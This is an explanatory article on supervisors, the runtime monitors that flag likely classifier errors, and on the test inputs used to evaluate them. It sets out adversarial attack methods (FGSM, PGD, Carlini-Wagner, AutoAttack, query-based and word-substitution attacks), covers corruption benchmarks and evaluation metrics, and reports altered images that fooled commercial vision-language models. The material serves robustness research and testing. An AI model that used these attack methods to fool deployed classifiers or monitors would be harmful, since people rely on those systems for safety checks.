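# Adversarial and natural test inputs for neural network supervisors

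## What is a supervisor, and on what inputs is it tested?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples, and even very good ones make mistakes. A supervisor is a second component that runs alongside the classifier. It scores how likely the classifier is to get each input wrong and flags the inputs with high scores. Engineers add a supervisor where an unnoticed mistake could cause serious harm, as in driving, medical diagnosis or aviation.

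A supervisor needs testing before anyone relies on it, and the tests require inputs on which classifiers fail. Researchers can get these by altering ordinary inputs until one particular classifier gets them wrong, or by collecting and making inputs that are hard for any classifier.

### From an image to a class

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Layer after layer transforms these numbers, and the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. A higher logit favours its class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials,

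p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

where z_i is the logit of class i and K is the number of classes. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, and that highest probability (here 0.67) is its softmax confidence.

Since the probabilities always add up to 1, the classifier outputs a class for any input. A digit classifier that receives a picture of a shoe can only answer with a digit from 0 to 9. The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. Raising the first logit in the example from 2 to 4 increases the confidence from 0.67 to 0.94.

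Confidence can therefore be high when it should be low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 86% on real digits that it got wrong. These figures are very poor estimates of the chance that the classifier is right. But the same experiments showed that confidence tends to be higher still on correct answers, and a supervisor can use that difference.

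### Score, threshold and rejection

The simplest supervisor's score is 1 minus the confidence. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) tested this supervisor among others in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, and their framework assumes only that a supervisor outputs a single number per input. Other supervisors compute the number from the input, from activity inside the network, or from disagreement among several networks. The developer sets a threshold above which the supervisor rejects an input. With a threshold of 0.2, the simplest supervisor rejects the image with confidence 0.67 (score 0.33) and accepts the one with confidence 0.94 (score 0.06).

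Systems respond differently when a supervisor rejects an input. Weiss and Tonella (2022) give several examples in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*: a self-driving car can turn on its warning lights and slowly stop, a diagnostic program can leave the image to a doctor, and a customer-facing service can ask the user for more information and try again. Henriksson and colleagues propose that vehicles switch to a "safe track", which is conventional software without machine learning that engineers can certify by established methods. A system can also send the rejected input to another model. In *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2023) describe a design in which a small model on the user's device answers the easy inputs, its supervisor sends the rest to a large remote model, and another supervisor checks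 the remote model's answers. Halving the number of remote requests barely lowered the whole system's accuracy.

A supervisor can flag an input that the classifier got right. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026), the monitor sends unfamiliar or borderline recordings to review whether or not the detector classified them correctly. A recording that passes is "correctly trusted" if the detector was right and "wrongly trusted", which is the critical failure, if it was not.

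A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but rejects more good predictions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its "residual hazard" is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor accepts, and its "availability cost" is the proportion of safe situations that the monitor rejects.

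Even the strictest threshold may let some wrong answers through. Henriksson and colleagues took a photograph classifier that was 91.9% accurate on its ordinary test images, mixed in photographs from a different collection, and counted every answer on those as an error. Some errors remained even among the images with the lowest scores. Some of these may have been correct answers counted as errors, because the second collection included kinds of animals and vehicles that the classifier had classes for.

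### The kinds of test input

Much of this research uses the same few image collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. According to *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024), Census Bureau employees and high school students wrote the digits. Fashion-MNIST, introduced in *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) as a drop-in replacement for MNIST, uses the same format for pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in ten categories. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cars and trucks. ImageNet is far larger. The yearly competition built on it covers hundreds of object categories and millions of photographs, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

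*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that MNIST is widely considered too easy for present-day research. People can read essentially all of its digits, which is partly an advantage for testing supervisors, because clear ordinary images make it easier to tell why a difficult one is difficult.

An unaltered, clearly written 4 from MNIST is a *nominal* input, an ordinary image of the kind the classifier learned from.

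To make an *adversarial* input, an algorithm adjusts the image's pixels by small amounts until the classifier outputs 9, using the classifier's responses to choose the adjustments. To a person, the image still looks like a 4.

Blurring the original 4 instead, or adding speckle like that from a bad camera sensor, produces a *corrupted* input. The image is degraded in a realistic way, without reference to any model, and still shows a 4.

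An *ambiguous* input is one whose class nobody can tell for certain, such as a hasty stroke that could be a 1 or a 4. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) formally defines an input x as truly ambiguous if P(c | x), the true probability that x belongs to class c, is above zero for more than one class.

A picture of an ankle boot is an *invalid* input for the digit classifier. It belongs to none of the classes, so P(c | x) is zero for every class c. Some authors also use "invalid" for unusual inputs that do have a clear class.

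*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) is a broader label for any input of a kind that the training data represent poorly. Weiss and Tonella's 2022 paper gives the example of the Roman numeral IV, which clearly means four, but a classifier trained only on Arabic digits has no basis for that answer. Corrupted and invalid images usually count as OOD too.

Of the five kinds of input italicized before OOD, only adversarial inputs have to be made using the model under test. Researchers can publish one set of corrupted digits for everyone to use, because a blurred 4 is blurred for every classifier. An adversarial 4, however, is made to fool a particular classifier, and another may read it correctly. This makes it harder to compare supervisors. Weiss and colleagues tested 16 supervisors on adversarial, corrupted, ambiguous and invalid images, but they had to leave the adversarial results blank for supervisors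 that pool the answers of several networks, because the attacks had targeted a single network.

Classifier uncertainty is a poor guide to which images are ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues inspected by hand the 300 MNIST test images whose softmax probabilities were most spread out across the classes, and judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous. Some of the others were invalid, and some were clear digits that the classifier was uncertain about. An input can thus lie at the classifier's decision boundary, where its output switches from one class to another, without being ambiguous to a competent reader, because ambiguity is a property of the problem rather than of the model.

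### Two sources of uncertainty

Most of the literature distinguishes two types of uncertainty that these inputs can cause. *Epistemic* uncertainty, such as that caused by the Roman numeral, comes from shortcomings of the model, and better training or better training data could in principle remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is inherent in the input: even a perfect model could not determine whether the hasty stroke is a 1 or a 4.

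The distinction matters because each kind of input calls for a different response. Weiss and colleagues imagine a system that checks ultrasound images for a type of cancer. If a scan shows an implant, which is rare in the training data, the network may misclassify it as a sign of disease. A human expert will not, so the system should send the scan to an expert for labelling and can then use it for further training. If the scan is of a familiar kind but does not contain enough information to decide, an expert would do no better, so the system should output an accurate probability, which the patient can use to decide about further tests. If someone uploads a picture that is not an ultrasound scan, the system should give no probability and raise an alert.

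The distinction between the two types of uncertainty depends on the input, because aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only given that input. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both types, points out that aleatoric uncertainty can shrink if one measures something more about each case. In the ultrasound example, a second scan from another angle might settle the question.

Whether uncertainty is "removable by more data" similarly depends on which data are added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a simple construction that has two types of input. All the training data are of the first type, and each label is an independent coin flip. A single hidden coin, tossed once, fixes the label of every input of the second type. One labelled example of the second type is enough to learn the result of that toss, but a million more examples of the first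 type give no information about it. By the same logic, adding more scans of patients without implants may do little to reduce the uncertainty about a patient who has one.

Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty measures. *Position* (2025), a critique of the terminology, describes a case where the data have ruled out all but two models, and these two contradict each other with full certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain possible. The rough distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is still useful for testing supervisors, mainly because a score that responds to one may not respond to the other.

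### How to measure a supervisor

Researchers test a supervisor by comparing the scores it gives to a set of nominal inputs and a set of hard ones. They usually summarize the comparison with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the proportion of hard inputs that the supervisor flags against the proportion of nominal inputs that it flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen hard input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen nominal one.

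Suppose three nominal inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three hard inputs score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Pairing each hard input with each nominal one gives nine pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the hard input scores higher. This holds for every pair except the hard input at 0.3 and the nominal input at 0.4. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect supervisor has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

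AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size, so a supervisor based on confidence can do well on random noise even when the network is confident about it. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, the noise got an average confidence of 91%, but real digits mostly got higher confidence, and the AUROC was 0.90.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the supervisor tends to rank the hard inputs as *less* suspicious than the nominal ones. On ambiguous digits, Weiss and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.17 for LSA and 0.31 for MDSA, two supervisors that compare the network's internal activity with the activity its training data produced. Reversing MDSA's scores would raise its 0.31 to 0.69, but it would also lower its AUROC on adversarial digits from 0.94 to 0.06.

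AUROC does not depend on how rare hard inputs are in practice. If 1 input in 100 is hard, a supervisor that flags 95% of hard inputs and 5% of nominal ones will flag 95 hard and 495 nominal inputs out of 10,000, so about five in six alerts are false alarms. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while a system in use runs at only one.

For this reason, many studies also report the false positive rate at 95% detection. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines the general form of this measure as the proportion of ordinary inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch a given percentage of the unusual ones. In the small example above, catching at least 95% of three hard inputs means catching all three. The threshold has to drop to 0.3, so the nominal input at 0.4 becomes a false alarm, and the false positive rate is one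 in three. On real data, too, a supervisor can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. With plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, the same paper reports an average AUROC of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 35%.

The two measures can also rank different supervisors first. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares detectors for agents that learn by trial and error, found that both measures ranked the same detector first for eight of nine types of anomaly, but not for the ninth.

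Readers comparing papers also need to check which of two definitions each one uses. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reverses the definition by setting the threshold so that 95% of *ordinary* inputs pass and reporting the proportion of unusual inputs that also pass. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers citing one another switch between the two versions without saying so. In the small example, both versions happen to give one in three. If the hard score of 0.5 were 0.35 instead, the false alarm rate would stay at one in three, but the proportion of missed hard inputs would double to two in three.

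## How is an input altered just enough to fool a given classifier?

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that makes adversarial inputs. Attacks differ mainly in how they measure the size of a change and in whether they look for the smallest change that fools the classifier or the most damaging change of a fixed size.

### Smallest change or fixed budget

Let x be the original image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let δ be the list of changes, so that the altered image is x + δ. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and stated the task as a minimisation:

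minimise ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

Here C(x + δ) is the class the classifier outputs, t is a wrong class the attacker picks in advance, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. An attack with a chosen t is *targeted*, while an *untargeted* attack accepts any wrong class. The size of the smallest untargeted change is the distance from the image to the nearest point on the decision boundary.

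The other common form fixes a perturbation budget ε and looks for the most damaging change that fits within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

Here y is the correct class and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier gives the correct class less probability. L is usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. If a classifier outputs probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the loss is 0.41 when the first class is correct and 2.41 when the third is.

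Finding the smallest change that fools a classifier helps, in principle, to determine whether any change within a budget ε can fool it. The classifier resists every change within ε exactly when the smallest change that fools it is larger than ε. But the two kinds of attack produce different images, which affects how easily a supervisor detects them. A minimising attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the classifier scores two classes almost equally. A budget attack continues further and often produces a wrong answer with high confidence.

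A budget attack can fail to fool the classifier, so *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) calls the altered image a "candidate" adversarial image until the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers usually report the *robust accuracy*, the proportion of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack.

### How to measure the size of a change

Most studies measure the change to an input with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If three pixels change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the L2 norm is 0.05 and the L-infinity norm is 0.04. A less common measure, L0, is the number of pixels that changed, which is 2 in this example.

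An L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so an attack may alter all of them. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, and a common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 of these steps, or 8/255 ≈ 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If an attack changes each number by 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is about 1.74.

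None of these norms matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Researchers use them because they are easy to calculate with and because a very small value guarantees that the image has hardly changed.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier with two classes shows how a change that is small at every pixel can reverse the answer. The classifier computes a score

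f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b,

with one weight for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and a constant b. It outputs one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose that every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05 and that a certain image has a score of 2. An attack has to lower the score by 2 to reach the decision boundary.

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the best strategy is to darken by ε every pixel with a positive weight and brighten by ε every pixel with a negative weight. Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.05ε, and all 784 together lower it by 39.2ε. The smallest sufficient ε is therefore 2/39.2, or about 0.051, a twentieth of the range from black to white.

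Under the L2 norm, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and its length is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. That norm is √(784 × 0.05²) = 28 × 0.05 = 1.4, so the smallest L2 change is 2/1.4, or about 1.43. In this example, both norms give the same altered image because all the weights have the same size. With unequal weights, the L-infinity solution would still change every pixel by the same amount, while the L2 solution would change pixels with larger weights more.

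The changes have this effect only because they are coordinated. If each pixel changed by 0.051 in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.07 instead of 2.

With four times as many pixels but the same weight sizes and score, the necessary change per pixel falls to a quarter, about 0.013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why adversarial inputs exist. They argued that many neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, a property that makes them easier to train. Others had suspected that the cause was the networks' strong nonlinearity.

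The calculation does not account for the limited range of pixel values. A pixel that is already black cannot become darker, so some of the ideal changes are impossible on a real digit and the attack needs a larger ε.

### L-BFGS, the first attack on deep image classifiers

No simple formula gives the smallest change that will fool a neural network, so most attacks follow the *gradient* of the loss, written ∇L, which gives for each pixel how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Developers train networks by using gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss, whereas an attack uses them to adjust the image while the weights stay fixed. Computing the gradient requires full access to the network, which researchers call *white-box* access.

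Szegedy and colleagues' attack was the first on deep image classifiers, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). It is targeted and minimises the L2 norm. The condition that the classifier must output t is hard to handle directly, so the attack replaces it with a penalty:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel between 0 and 1.

The first term favours a small change, and the second favours an image that the classifier assigns to t. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the image barely moves and keeps its class, and if c is too small, the change is larger than necessary. The attack solves the problem for a series of values of c to find the closest image that the classifier assigns to t. It solves each one with L-BFGS, the general-purpose optimisation algorithm the attack is named after.

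On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues altered images until a network with two hidden layers of 200 units got every one of them wrong. The average change (root mean square) was 0.065 per pixel, close to the 0.051 of the linear example. Larger random noise, of 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors in the same network. When the noise was so strong that the digits were hardly readable, 51% of the classifications were still correct.

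### From one step to many: FGSM, BIM and PGD

L-BFGS is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which needs only one gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient. FGSM brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, whichever raises the loss. This is the same strategy as in the linear example. For a two-class linear model it finds the most damaging change exactly, but for a neural network it only approximates that change, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image.

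FGSM makes the largest change its L-infinity limit allows, even when a smaller one would fool the classifier. In the linear example, ε = 0.25 would lower the score by 0.25 × 39.2 = 9.8, from 2 to −7.8, although a change of 0.051 per pixel would be enough to reach the boundary. When Goodfellow and colleagues used this ε on MNIST, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

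The *basic iterative method* (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, also fills an L-infinity budget but takes many small steps:

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ, y))).

Each step changes each pixel by α and then computes a new gradient at the new image, so later steps can change direction. The clip function moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and also keeps its brightness valid. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale, and took ten steps for ε = 8.

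The researchers compared the attacks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. FGSM with a budget of 2/255 halved the classifier's accuracy, but raising the budget to 32/255 reduced it only slightly further. BIM was more effective than FGSM at budgets below 48/255. They also tried a targeted version that lowers the loss for the class the classifier considers least likely, which produces more striking errors, such as a dog classified as an aeroplane. Many of the adversarial images still fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone.

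*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) generalises BIM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and repeat

xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ, y))),

where Π (the "projection") moves the result to the nearest permitted image. Under the L-infinity norm this is the same as clipping. Under the L2 norm, the projection shortens the whole change to length ε if it has become too long, and the step usually follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. PGD fills a budget, and researchers often run it from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

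A search that follows gradients can get stuck at an image where every small change lowers the loss, even though another image within the budget has a much higher loss. To see how serious this problem is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. The team conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but accepted that a few isolated images with much higher losses might exist.

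They also used PGD for *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Their CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing it only with FGSM would have overestimated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

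### DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack

*DeepFool* returns to minimisation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use the fact that the smallest change to a linear classifier has an exact formula. For two classes and the L2 norm it is

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²,

which for the linear example again gives a change of length 1.43. Their untargeted attack treats the network as if it were linear, moves the image accordingly, and repeats the calculation at the new point until the class changes.

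With more than two classes, each step has to choose which boundary to approach. DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with class k as

|f_k − f_current| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_current‖₂,

which is the gap between the two classes' outputs divided by how quickly that gap can close. Suppose one rival class trails by 1 and the gap closes at a rate of 0.5 per unit of distance, while another trails by 2 and the gap closes at a rate of 4. The distances are 2 and 0.5, so DeepFool heads for the second rival, although the classifier considers it less likely. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so the attack finally enlarges the total change by 2% to cross it. An L-infinity version uses the corresponding formula for that norm.

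On one MNIST network, the L2 norm of DeepFool's change averaged 20% of the image's L2 norm. The average was 25% for L-BFGS and 100% for FGSM, with FGSM's ε just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. DeepFool took 0.11 seconds per image, L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds, and FGSM took 0.02 seconds. DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest possible change, because each step relies on a linear approximation.

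Carlini and Wagner set out to find even smaller changes, and their attack also minimises. The L2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(max{z_i(x′) : i ≠ t} − z_t(x′), −κ).

The function g takes the highest logit among the other classes and subtracts the logit of the target class t. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the second class as the target, g is 2 − 1 = 1. With κ = 0, g falls to zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the others, and after that the attack only tries to make the change to the input smaller. Setting κ to 5 makes the attack continue until the target's logit is 5 above the next highest, so the attacker can use κ to choose how confident the wrong answer should be.

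The attack writes each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1), where v can be any number. This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can vary v freely without producing an invalid image. The attack also uses a binary search to look for the smallest c that still gives the wrong class. In this attack's formula, c multiplies the classification term, so a small c favours a small change.

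On MNIST, with the easiest target class for each image, the attack made an average L2 change of 1.36, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, however, its L-infinity version needed a change of 0.0092 per pixel, more than the 0.0078 needed by an iterated gradient-sign attack.

Using logits instead of probabilities mattered against *defensive distillation*, a training method meant to protect networks. The method had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image with their attacks. They found that the defence made the logits so large that the softmax probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1, and the computer rounded most gradients of the usual loss to zero. Many earlier attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow, even though adversarial images still existed close to the originals. Researchers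 call this effect *gradient masking*.

### Attacks that see only the answers

An attacker who has no access to the network's weights and gradients, as is often the case, can attack another network and hope that the result *transfers*. Szegedy and colleagues found that some of their adversarial images also fooled networks with a different structure or different training data. Transfer is less reliable than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 64.2% accuracy on images made by attacking an independently trained copy, compared with 50.0% when they applied the same attack directly.

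Another option is to query the classifier repeatedly. If it returns a score for each class, the attacker can try random changes and keep those that bring it closer to an error. *Square Attack* does this by changing square patches of the image, and it uses all of the change allowed by a preset limit. If the classifier returns only a class, an attack can start from a very different image that the classifier already puts in another class and move it gradually towards the original, undoing any step that restores the correct class. This kind of attack minimises the change to the original.

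Querying the classifier also works for text, where small numerical changes to words are impossible. TextFooler and PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) replace words with similar ones and need only the classifier's output probabilities. TextFooler removes each word in turn to measure how much the output depends on it. Starting with the most influential word, it collects words with similar meanings, discards those that do not fit grammatically or that change the sentence's meaning too much according to a separate language model, and tries the rest. PWWS takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and finds the one for each word that most lowers the probability of the correct class. It then ranks the words by the size of this drop, weighted by how influential each word is.

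Both attacks replace one word at a time and stop when the predicted class changes. This is closer to minimising the number of changed words than to using up a budget of changes, but it does not guarantee the smallest number. Whether the sentence keeps its meaning depends on the quality of the synonyms.

### AutoAttack, a standard combination

Like defensive distillation, other defences seemed strong because the attacks used to test them were weak or poorly adjusted. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combines four attacks into *AutoAttack*, which has no settings for the user to tune. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four attacks.

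Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (Auto-PGD, or APGD). They begin with large steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the search has stalled. After halving it, they resume from the best image found so far.

One version uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a new loss that large logits cannot disable. In its basic form, this "difference of logits ratio" (DLR) is

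DLR = −(z_y − max{z_i : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, it equals −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, while the cross-entropy loss drops from 0.41 to practically zero. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries nine wrong classes.

The third attack, FAB, minimises the size of the change, and AutoAttack counts the attack as successful if that change is within ε. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries per image and needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

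Three CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's tests show why the combination helps. The first is an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. The second uses a training method that controls where the decision boundary lies ("level sets"), and the third keeps only the strongest signals in each layer ("k-winners-take-all"). The budget is 8/255 for the first network and 0.031, almost the same, for the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

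| Network | Unaltered | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The four attacks give similar results for the first network. For the second, the cross-entropy attack almost completely fails because nearly all its gradients vanish. For the third, FAB finds no adversarial inputs, and Square Attack outperforms all the attacks that use gradients. Across 49 networks, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in every case but one, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64% to zero.

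Even when all four attacks in this combination fail on an image, a better attack might still succeed, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value. The public leaderboard RobustBench now lists a robust accuracy of 7.4% for the k-winners-take-all network, a figure testers reached mainly by running Square Attack 30 times.

### How robust are current models?

RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by their robust accuracy. Its standard test is AutoAttack, but the *RobustBench* paper also invites *adaptive* attacks, which outsiders design against a particular defence.

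On the April 2026 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy is 73.71%, achieved by a large 2024 network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.68%, so for about one test image in five, it classifies the original correctly but misclassifies an altered version. An ordinary undefended network is 94.78% accurate on unaltered images and 0% accurate under attack.

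*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28% under AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. An attack that uses a smooth approximation of this operation to compute gradients lowers the figure to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks by the lower number and puts MeanSparse second.

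The 98 defended networks that Bunzel compared have an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. On unaltered images, they are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a similar structure.

These attacks also work on vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. The attacker aims for a wrong description instead of a wrong class. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered images submitted to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web pages. All three models described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants, and a picture of a dog in terms of tools. The attacker had no access to the models' internals. These individual examples show that such errors are possible, but not how common they are.

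Success rates vary greatly between models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested targeted attacks on four small open models and found that the success rate generally rose with the perturbation budget ε. Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted attacks with small budgets but became much more vulnerable at larger ones, while the success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed near 2% at every budget.

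*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used an older open model to alter both images and their captions, then asked other models whether each image matched its caption. One existing attack succeeded 65% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 67% against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 91% against LLaVA-Mistral-7B. Among the small commercial models tested, the GPT-5 versions were more robust than the GPT-4.1 versions.

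## How are corrupted, ambiguous, invalid and naturally shifted test inputs made?

A short program can make corrupted inputs without an adversarial attack, by blurring every image in a test set or adding noise to it. The corrupted images can be used with any classifier. Ambiguous images are harder to make because they must be unclear to people, not just to one network.

### Corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three types add noise, such as the Gaussian noise of a camera in low light. Four imitate the blur caused by an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards the object. Snow, frost, fog and changed brightness imitate weather and daylight. The other four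 are digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption between photographs, for example by giving each its own fog. CIFAR-10-C is made the same way from CIFAR-10.

The benchmark measures average performance over the corruptions, while robust accuracy under attack measures the worst case within a budget. If a classifier gets 74 of the 75 versions of a photograph right, its average accuracy on that photograph is almost perfect, but a worst-case measure would count the photograph as a failure.

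Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities of each type and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. ResNet-50 scored 77% on this measure, averaged over the 15 types. On unaltered photographs it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so progress on clean images had carried over only partly to corrupted ones. The newer networks were hardly any better than AlexNet when measured by how much their error rates rose under corruption.

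The review *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a later objection that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications. The benchmark treats each image as if its corruption were new to the classifier. But a camera in fog takes many foggy pictures in a row, and a system could adapt to them. The objection matters less for a supervisor that has to react to the first foggy image.

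In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) started with 31 corruptions for MNIST images and kept 15. Seven are adapted from ImageNet-C. The others include rotating or shifting the digit, drawing a zigzag over it and reducing it to its outlines. Mu and Gilmer wanted realistic, varied corruptions that caused errors but left the digit readable. They checked readability by eye and chose a severity for each corruption that exposed weaknesses of convolutional networks, the usual type of image classifier.

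MNIST-C therefore depends partly on models, since a corruption that such networks handled easily was less likely to be included. But nobody fitted the individual images to a network. "Pessimal noise", one of the 16 corruptions left out of the benchmark, is closer to an attack. Its developers trained the noise pattern to raise one network's loss, then applied the same pattern to every image.

A simple convolutional network classified 99.2% of the original digits correctly and 91.2% of the corrupted ones. Its accuracy varied widely with the type of corruption. It was 98.3% with shot noise, 67.2% on outlines and 56.3% on shifted digits. Because the classifier still gets most images in a corrupted test set right, a supervisor that accepts a corrupted image is not necessarily making a mistake.

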